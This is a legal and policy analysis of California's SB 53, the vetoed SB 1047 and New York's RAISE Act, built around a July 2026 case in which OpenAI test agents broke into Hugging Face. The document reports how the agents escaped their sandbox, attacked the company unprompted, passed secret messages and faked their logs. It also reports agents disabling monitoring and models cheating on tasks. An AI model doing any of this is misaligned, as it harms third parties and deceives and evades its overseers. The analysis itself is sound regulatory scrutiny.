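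The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and it was still unresolved whether the model's February release broke SB 53. The office's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

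The episode fits a forecast in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It said enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law had no systematic way to verify compliance. Here, an outside group checked compliance and a journalist pressed both sides for answers. Supporters of SB 53 can point out that, because of the law, the outside group could accuse OpenAI of acting illegally, not just of breaking a voluntary promise.

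### What the state knows and the public doesn't

There are no public figures for how many critical safety incidents companies reported to Cal OES in 2026, or how many employees reported dangers to the attorney general. The public can't request these reports or the summaries of risks from internal use, although a company or employee can speak publicly.

The first official information is due in 2027, when Cal OES begins its yearly anonymised summaries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The statute also requires the attorney general to produce a similar summary of covered employees' reports. Both requirements start on 1 January 2027, so neither summary was late in early December 2026.

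These summaries may not reveal much. With perhaps five large developers covered, a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the company, which gives officials a reason to publish little more than totals. A total of zero wouldn't show that the year had been safe, because the law sets a high bar for reportable incidents, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes. Companies did not have to report even the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

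A low number of employee reports would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that companies dealt with concerns internally, that few people qualified for protection, or that employees were afraid to come forward.

Sharing reports among states could at least help officials compare what companies tell each state. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. The public would still have to rely on the yearly summaries.

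### Two policy institutes and the state's own review

Two longer assessments appeared in the autumn of 2026, from institutes with different politics. Both supported starting with transparency.

*Regulating the Frontier*, written by John Bailey and published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) on 22 October 2026, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can, a view consistent with AEI's response to the 2024 veto of SB 1047.

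The Carnegie Endowment followed on 10 November with *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could take over AI research. The report mainly aims to guide officials who must decide, for example, how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports need attention first, so it is more useful as advice than as a measure of whether SB 53 has worked.

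Several of its contributors had a stake in the policy. Lead writer Scott Singer and Ian Klaus also co-wrote the 2025 California report that shaped SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor, co-led that project and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen, also a writer, now works at Cal OES, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an outside adviser who opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these new jobs and states that all three finished their work on it before moving. The contributors' experience probably improves the practical advice, but people who helped design a policy are less independent judges of it.

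Carnegie's claim that SB 53 would produce evidence for later policy is hard to assess until the state publishes its first summaries. So far, the strongest evidence has come from companies disclosing incidents that SB 53 did not require them to disclose, and from outsiders comparing published documents.

The state has meanwhile become less willing to let companies set their own standards. In September, Newsom ordered a review of the law, and on 18 November he released recommendations from state agencies and outside experts. The agencies and experts propose that the state set baseline standards, that companies undergo independent testing throughout development, and that more incidents become reportable, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are only proposals, but in them the agencies and experts accept much of the critics'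 argument that SB 53 relies too heavily on companies' own promises.

### Has the law hurt the industry?

Opponents had mostly hedged their predictions of harm, saying that AI development "could" or "might" move out of California or abroad. The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reported that, after the signing, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz worried most about SB 53 setting a precedent for other states.

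The available investment figures show no sign of a general flight from California. According to the Los Angeles Times, an August 2026 report found that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year. About half was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most duties under SB 53, so investors were still willing to fund companies covered by the law.

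The newspaper's comparison with other states is less reliable. It put California's share at about 90% of all US venture capital, which would be nine times as much as the rest of the country combined. But it also said the amount was three times more than every other state combined, which implies a share of 75% to 80%. The two figures are inconsistent, though both give California a large majority.

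The law's effect on where companies locate is harder to check. As of early December 2026, no covered developer was publicly known to have left California because of SB 53, but a company can move some of its research or hiring without moving its headquarters. In a May 2025 report, the governor's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California. Repeating the count with the same list would show how many have left since.

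None of these figures isolates the law's effect. Investment might have been even higher without SB 53, and the national AI boom was large enough to hide a substantial cost. A few enormous deals also make up much of the total, so it is a poor guide to conditions for smaller companies.

The usual comparison, between covered companies and similar uncovered ones before and after the law took effect, doesn't work well here because very few companies are covered, and they differ from the rest in size, products and access to money. Comparing California with other states doesn't work well either. According to Mondaq, the law applies to any frontier developer whose models Californians can use, wherever the developer is based. New York and Illinois have also passed similar laws. If leaving California doesn't remove the burden, companies' decisions to stay don't show that the burden is small.

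The large developers' behaviour is slightly better evidence. OpenAI, which hadn't supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it, The Next Web reported. A company probably wouldn't ask for more of a law that was doing it serious damage. However, OpenAI made the request after its models had attacked Hugging Face, when it had good reason to appear cooperative. A rich company can also pay compliance costs that might strain a smaller rival.

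The strongest warning about SB 53 was that it would drive AI companies and their investors out of California, which did not happen in the law's first eleven months. The Chamber of Progress made a more modest complaint in 2025, that the law would make developers spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks". Some of those risks no longer look hypothetical after the incidents of 2026, though none of the incidents caused a catastrophe as the law defines it. Companies did have to write and maintain new documents, but without figures for the time and resources this took, it is unclear whether the burden was significant.

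## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is an AI system that takes a long series of actions on its own to reach a goal.) Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and that OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July. By then, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, and its findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that justified it. State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

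### Why the law did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the agency later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither of them specified which part of the law's definition of a critical safety incident the attack failed to meet. But the definition covers only four kinds of incident, so each can be compared with the known facts.

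| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What fits the attack | What is missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury | Nothing known | Both the theft and the injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without human supervision, by models that evaded their developer's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
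| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | The loss of control | The injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Signs of deception | Whether the attack demonstrated enough added risk |

The $1 billion threshold is harder to reach because the California Legislature excluded any fall in the value of a company's shares. A serious breach can easily cost a company more in market value than in repairs.

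The injury requirement is the main reason this attack fell outside the law. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to the bill added this requirement. If loss of control alone had been enough to trigger reporting, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

The deception clause is the only one left that is open to real argument. In July, Arnold and Llerena, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, weren't sure the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking a log seems like deception on any ordinary reading. Snow had testified about two weeks before METR published, but the agency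 gave no sign in September that it had changed its mind.

SB 53's exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, and KQED's would let developers keep quiet about much of what goes wrong in testing.

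The hardest condition to meet is probably the last one, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far from the mass harm the law describes. But the clause requires only a greater risk of catastrophe, and about 700 agents had just carried out an unsupervised attack on a real company, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. The law sets no baseline for measuring the increase. Cal OES's conclusion is defensible, but the Attorney General could have argued the opposite, and only a court could have settled it.

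This question is also hard for a company to answer in the 15 days it has to decide whether to file. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception, or signals a greater danger, until someone has investigated. The report is supposed to produce that information.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. So legislators had knowingly set the thresholds above anything that had happened by 2025. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

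SB 53's duty to report incidents clearly did not cover the attack, but other parts of the law were relevant. OpenAI still had to follow its own framework, which must cover models that get around oversight during internal use, and to send Cal OES its summaries of such risks. The agency runs a confidential online portal for these summaries, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so officials may know more about OpenAI's internal testing than the public does.

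### What a report would have added

If the deception clause had applied, OpenAI would have had to give the state only a few basic facts, in a confidential report. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already gave a fuller account. KQED reports that the company also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The gap in the law therefore did the public little harm in this case.

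The gap matters more for incidents that companies keep to themselves. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases of their models getting into other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 did not cover those either. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Most of these incidents may have been minor, and it is unclear how many the state would have heard about without an investigation.

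Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI set the terms of the outside review. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their report was still far more informative than an SB 53 filing would have been, but it couldn't show what OpenAI knew and when, which Nathan Calvin of Encode had raised as a question with Mission Local.

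California's data-breach law already requires a company to disclose that someone has hacked it, as KQED notes. In a case like this one, that duty would fall on the victim, while the developer of the models that did the hacking may have no duty to tell the public anything.

### Would SB 1047 have served better?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Readers can check this claim, at least on reporting, against the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

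The vetoed bill listed four ways a safety incident could arise. Two fit the attack well: a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both could apply even if nobody was hurt.

However, an incident on any of the four routes had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued, much as they might under SB 53, that a break-in with little damage does not demonstrate an increased risk of such harm. The number of routes therefore helps Wiener's argument less than he suggests.

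| | SB 53, deception clause | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the model deceive its developer? | Yes | No |
| Exception for tests | Yes, if designed to elicit the deception | None |
| Required link to disaster | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Demonstrably increased risk of critical harm |
| Property damage that counts as a disaster | Over $1 billion | At least $500 million |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
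| Who receives the report | Cal OES | Attorney General |

Wiener is probably right. The argument under SB 1047 would have been about one condition, with a lower damage threshold, rather than the three at issue under SB 53. SB 1047 might also have led OpenAI to report some of the May and June incidents to the Attorney General before the July attack, which would have been more useful than a quicker report of an attack that was about to become public anyway. But OpenAI could only have reported incidents it had noticed, and the state alleges that it ignored or missed the signs.

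#### Could it have prevented the attack?

Calvin made the stronger claim that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and a requirement that companies do more to prevent such incidents. The bill's text partly supports this.

One of SB 1047's toughest provisions would probably not have applied to the attack. It banned the use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but made an exception for use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The state could have argued that a test with such poor containment wasn't reasonable, but the drafters seem to have been thinking mainly about what happens once a model leaves the laboratory.

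The shutdown requirement would have applied during testing, but it might not have helped much. A developer can shut down a misbehaving model only after noticing the problem, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, Hugging Face had already stopped it.

Other parts of SB 1047 were more promising. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, from before training began, to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2026. An auditor who looked closely at OpenAI's test environment might have found weaknesses in it, but the first audit might not have been finished by July, or the auditor might have concentrated on paperwork. Penalties could have exceeded $10 million for a violation that caused property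 damage or theft, which would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to check its containment. There is no way to test whether these provisions would have prevented the attack.

A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by about two years. The delay was only about one year for the basic duties. The two-year estimate better fits independent AI auditing, because Newsom signed California's first laws on it in September 2026, about two years after the veto.

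#### Who was right in 2024?

Wiener also said that people had called the risks science fiction, and that "it turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." In an August 2024 letter, eight members of Congress had described SB 1047's concerns as "hypothetical." That was fair at the time, because no AI model was known to have done anything like the July 2026 attack. But if they meant that lawmakers could safely wait, the attack less than two years later suggests they were wrong.

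But SB 1047 was about mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million, and the July attack caused neither. The attack shows that models can escape their developer's control and attack a real company, which many critics had treated as far off, but it is weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the letter's signatories, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna still wanted a federal regulator instead.

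Wiener's emphasis had shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign. By September he was stressing what had been lost because of the veto. Either his campaign for Congress or the additional evidence about the attack that had come out in between could explain the change.

### The Attorney General turns to older laws

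A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened his own investigation by early September. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, notes that OpenAI had already made binding security commitments to Bonta in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. They included an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

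On 30 September Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI, which he described as part of a broader inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to providing information, and had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organisations.

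California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment.

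The case rests on two older areas of law:

- California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents into other organisations' systems without permission.
- A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Here the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

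The front page of the complaint cites these two laws and not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. For example, if the state could show that OpenAI broke its own framework, it could use that violation to support its first claim. SB 53 does not prevent the state from suing under older laws, since legislators wrote that its duties are "cumulative" and do not limit existing remedies.

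Bonta had good reasons to build the case on general law. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek fines but doesn't provide for a court order making a developer change how it tests its models. The nuisance and unfair competition claims can lead to such an order. SB 53 also bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and a company's compliance with its framework, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such limit.

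The fines are a smaller part of the case. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, IBTimes UK reports. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than half the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count very differently, for instance by treating every misleading statement as a violation, so this is only an illustration. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits that came from the alleged misconduct, and that could be worth much more.

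OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI laboratories have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta somewhat support his point about other laboratories. A problem can be unlawful even if it is common, but competitors' practices may affect whether a judge considers OpenAI's precautions unreasonable.

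The two sides disagree about how open the company has been. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions" about its incidents, so their full extent remained unknown. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own report in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That may be closer to SB 53's deception clause than the Hugging Face attack was, because it concerns agents working inside the company rather than models in a hacking test. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reported it to Cal OES.

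No court has ruled on either claim. The nuisance claim looks harder to predict, because the known victims so far are a limited number of organisations and much of the state's argument concerns what might happen next.

### New rules, but the same definition

OpenAI was among the first to ask for changes. In August it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, specifically for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's internal controls, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. This wording describes the July attack closely. The passages Engadget quotes would make companies watch for such incidents, which is a different thing from making them tell the state. (Engadget also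 wrote that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill didn't exist until January 2025. OpenAI's opposition that year was to SB 1047.)

Governor Newsom's office answered criticism of the 2024 veto by pointing to SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September Newsom signed an executive order to speed up the state's oversight of AI. According to CBS News, the order called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, as well as the review of SB 53 that produced November's recommendations. The bill he vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Research is a much smaller step than a requirement, and a reliable switch may be hard to build for agents that can spread across many machines.

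He also signed two laws about the people who check AI systems, which the law firm WilmerHale summarises on Mondaq:

- SB 813, signed on 9 September, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which evaluate whether AI systems and models comply with laws and standards. The Government Operations Agency must write the rules on their qualifications, independence and operation.
- AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering or carrying out the audits it covers. From 2029 auditors must meet standards of independence and transparency, and they must keep their records for at least ten years.

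As WilmerHale describes them, both laws regulate auditors. Neither requires frontier developers to hire one, which SB 1047 would have done. They could make a later mandate easier to pass by ensuring that qualified auditors exist. Legislators introduced both bills in 2025, before the attack, though the attack may have helped them pass. The executive order and November's recommendations are better examples of a response to the attack.

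In February 2026, before the attack, Wiener said that mandatory audits could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). He did not indicate how likely this was, so the prediction gets no verdict here. The next governor takes office in January 2027, and the state's advisers now favour independent testing.

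None of the September measures changed what counts as a critical safety incident. The November recommendations would make more incidents reportable, but the legislature had not acted on them as of early December 2026. An identical attack would raise the same doubts about whether the developer had to report it.

Legislators face a difficult choice about how far to widen the definition. Cal OES reasonably argues that a state office doesn't need to hear about every security problem at an AI company. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a law covering all such behaviour would produce many trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. They would let companies report less urgent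 incidents periodically, and give an agency power to adjust the list and ask follow-up questions.

That seems workable, because even if OpenAI had filed a separate report on each of the 80 or so cases in which it lost control of its agents, Cal OES would have received only about 80 short statements. New York and Illinois use the same definition as California's present one, so they share the problem.

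## New York's RAISE Act: from a stricter bill to alignment with California

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader rule on AI incidents than California's. It would have required reports of stolen model weights and failed controls even if nobody was hurt. It would also have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to replace most of its text with California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so only some of the predictions about it can be judged now.

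### The bill of June 2025

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it on 12 June by a near-unanimous vote, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared its purpose to that of seatbelts and airbags.

The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), put duties on a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill also covered distilled models, which compute thresholds usually miss, if their computing cost exceeded $5 million. In distillation, a developer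 uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

Before deploying a frontier model, the developer had to write and publish a safety and security protocol, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and implement appropriate safeguards. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could demand a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol.

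The strictest provision forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for development and evaluation, so the ban would also have applied to dangerous models used only in-house.

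The Attorney General could have sought court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if no harm had occurred. In that respect, the New York bill went further than the final version of SB 1047, which allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat.

*RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading published while the bill awaited the governor's decision, called the bill "centrally a transparency bill". That description fits most of the text, which is about documents and reports. But the ban went beyond transparency, because it would have let a court decide after the fact that a company should not have released its model.

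The June bill was gentler than the law that replaced it in one respect, because it would have been hard to prove that harm from a person's misuse of a model counted against the developer. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it.

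Legislators had already softened the bill by then. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website required yearly outside audits and protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. Bores explained that New York labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

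### How it became California's law

A New York governor who dislikes parts of a bill can negotiate a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. MultiState reports that Hochul threatened to either replace the bill's entire text with California's law or veto it. Bores then negotiated a compromise that used much of SB 53 but kept several New York provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025.

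Her reasons are only partly known. In a press release quoted by LexBlog, she said that the act "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and called the result unified. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found no public explanation for why she pushed for the change. They thought California's approach probably seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

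The second bill took three months. The Senate passed it on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The stricter June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, or about 19 March. On a literal count, it was therefore in force for about a week, too short a time to test anything, before the second bill moved the start date to 2027.

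MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) emphasised the March bill's new registration and reporting duties, whereas Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* emphasised what the amendments removed. Both are accurate, but the removals matter more. The table compares the three texts.

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Final RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
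| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million in total on frontier training | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as final RAISE Act |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No special rule | No special rule |
| Casualties that count as a disaster | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Release of an unreasonably dangerous model | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
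| Incidents to report | Include weight theft and control failures that show increased risk, even without injury | Mostly those causing death or injury | Same as final RAISE Act |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives them | Attorney General and homeland security division | DIGIT | Cal OES |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
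| Court orders | Yes | Not in the act | Not in the act |
| Registration and fees | None | Both | None |
| New duties without legislation | No | DIGIT can add reporting and publication duties | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | None | None | For covered employees |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold helps start-ups most. The June bill would have imposed every duty on a start-up that had spent $150 million training a frontier model, whatever it earned. The final law, like SB 53, imposes only the lighter duties on a start-up below the revenue threshold, and the Attorney General can't seek fines if the start-up neglects them.

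### What still differs from SB 53

#### Registration and fees

The final text, Senate bill 8828 on the New York State Senate's website, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the costs. The statement must list the company's offices, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% or did so in the past five years, while a public company must list only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership.

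The most useful product of this may be the list of registered companies that DIGIT must publish, though none of it makes a model safer. California has no such list, and estimates of how many companies SB 53 covers have ranged from one to five. Because New York uses the same definition, its list should show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, at least among those active in the state.

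A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any fees it owes. A full year of penalties would cost $365,000 before fees, which is very little for a company of this size. The Attorney General might also argue that the missing statement is a required document, which would allow a fine of up to $1 million.

The fees could cost more than the fines. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, including computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If five companies shared that sum equally, each would pay

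$10.4 million ÷ 5 = $2.08 million,

about twice the maximum fine for a first violation. The real bills may look quite different. The act calls for "pro rata shares" without saying what they should be proportional to, and some of the budget is for one-off costs. Still, a fee of that size would be about 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million line and far less for the largest laboratories.

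#### The 72-hour window

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't wait until its investigation is finished to report, as National Law Review (2026) warns, though it can file an amended report later.

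The initial report contains the same few basic facts in both states. A company operating in both would probably write one report for New York and send California a copy. If so, New York's deadline would become the national one in practice, and the extra burden on companies would be having to report sooner.

The shorter deadline matters less than it did in the June bill, because the final law applies it to far fewer events. The earlier text covered any critical failure of controls, and any model acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face met that last condition, but they couldn't have argued that it was exempt because no one was injured. The final law copies California's narrower definition, so the shorter deadline will rarely apply.

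#### DIGIT's power to make rules

DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, could change that. The act lets it adopt rules to carry out the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The act gives an explicitly open-ended list of examples, including reporting what happened after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

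If its rulemaking power is read broadly, DIGIT could require companies to report thefts of model weights or a model's escape from a test environment even when nobody was hurt, without new legislation. A developer might object that the office was rewriting the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. It is unclear whether the Attorney General could fine a company for breaking such a rule, because the penalty clause refers to documents and incident reports required under the act itself. Still, DIGIT's rulemaking power is probably the most important difference between the two laws, because California's agencies have no comparable power.

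In October 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) named California's technology department as the agency with broader regulatory authority. By the end of the negotiations, New York's office had the broader authority because it could add duties, while California's department could only recommend changes.

Some smaller differences also favour the regulator. In California a company can choose another reasonable schedule for its summaries of internal risks by notifying the state, whereas in New York DIGIT must agree to the schedule. New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the company "approaches" them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck thinks the different verb may make no practical difference, though it could suggest a slightly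 greater expectation of action in New York.

#### The Attorney General

The June bill would have given the Attorney General the central role, in which she would have received reports and nearly unredacted protocols and could have sought court orders. Under the final act, her role is mostly to bring lawsuits. DIGIT receives the reports and must consider passing them on to her where appropriate.

Gluck's comparison lists court orders among the Attorney General's remedies, but the enforcement section of bill 8828, the version that became law, provides only for fines. Letitia James, the current Attorney General, may still be able to get a court order by using a general power to sue businesses for persistent illegality. New York's attorneys general have long used that power, and the RAISE Act doesn't limit remedies under other laws. California's suit against OpenAI also relies on older statutes.

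### What opponents predicted

#### Models withheld from New York

Some opponents said developers would respond to the bill by keeping their best models out of New York. This threat is more coherent than the claim that companies would escape SB 1047 by moving to Texas. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could avoid it by not developing or running models there and not serving New Yorkers.

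A developer that stayed out of New York would give up a lot to avoid a law so close to California's. A company that complies with SB 53 already has a framework and a transparency report, so it would avoid only the fees, the registration and the faster reports. The June bill gave developers a stronger reason to stay away, since it carried larger fines and the risk that a court would later judge a release unreasonable. The prediction can't be tested for that bill. It could still come true under the final law, though that would be surprising.

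Future of Privacy Forum and MultiState both think the same geographical limit could help the act survive a claim that New York is burdening interstate commerce. Their forecast can't be checked until someone sues and a court rules on that claim.

#### The wrong target

The day before the Senate vote, City Journal's opinion article *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) argued that the bill aimed at the wrong thing. It said the danger of biological or chemical weapons lay in access to the raw materials, not in AI. It also said that training a model to refuse bad requests works poorly against determined attackers, and that companies were already turning to safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and live monitoring.

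The point about raw materials is partly right for weapons, since building one takes more than instructions. It doesn't apply to cyberattacks or loss of control, the other dangers these laws address, and agents needed no materials to break into Hugging Face a year later. The point about outside safeguards doesn't really count against the bill, which required "appropriate safeguards" without saying where they should be, so a developer could have relied on filters and monitoring.

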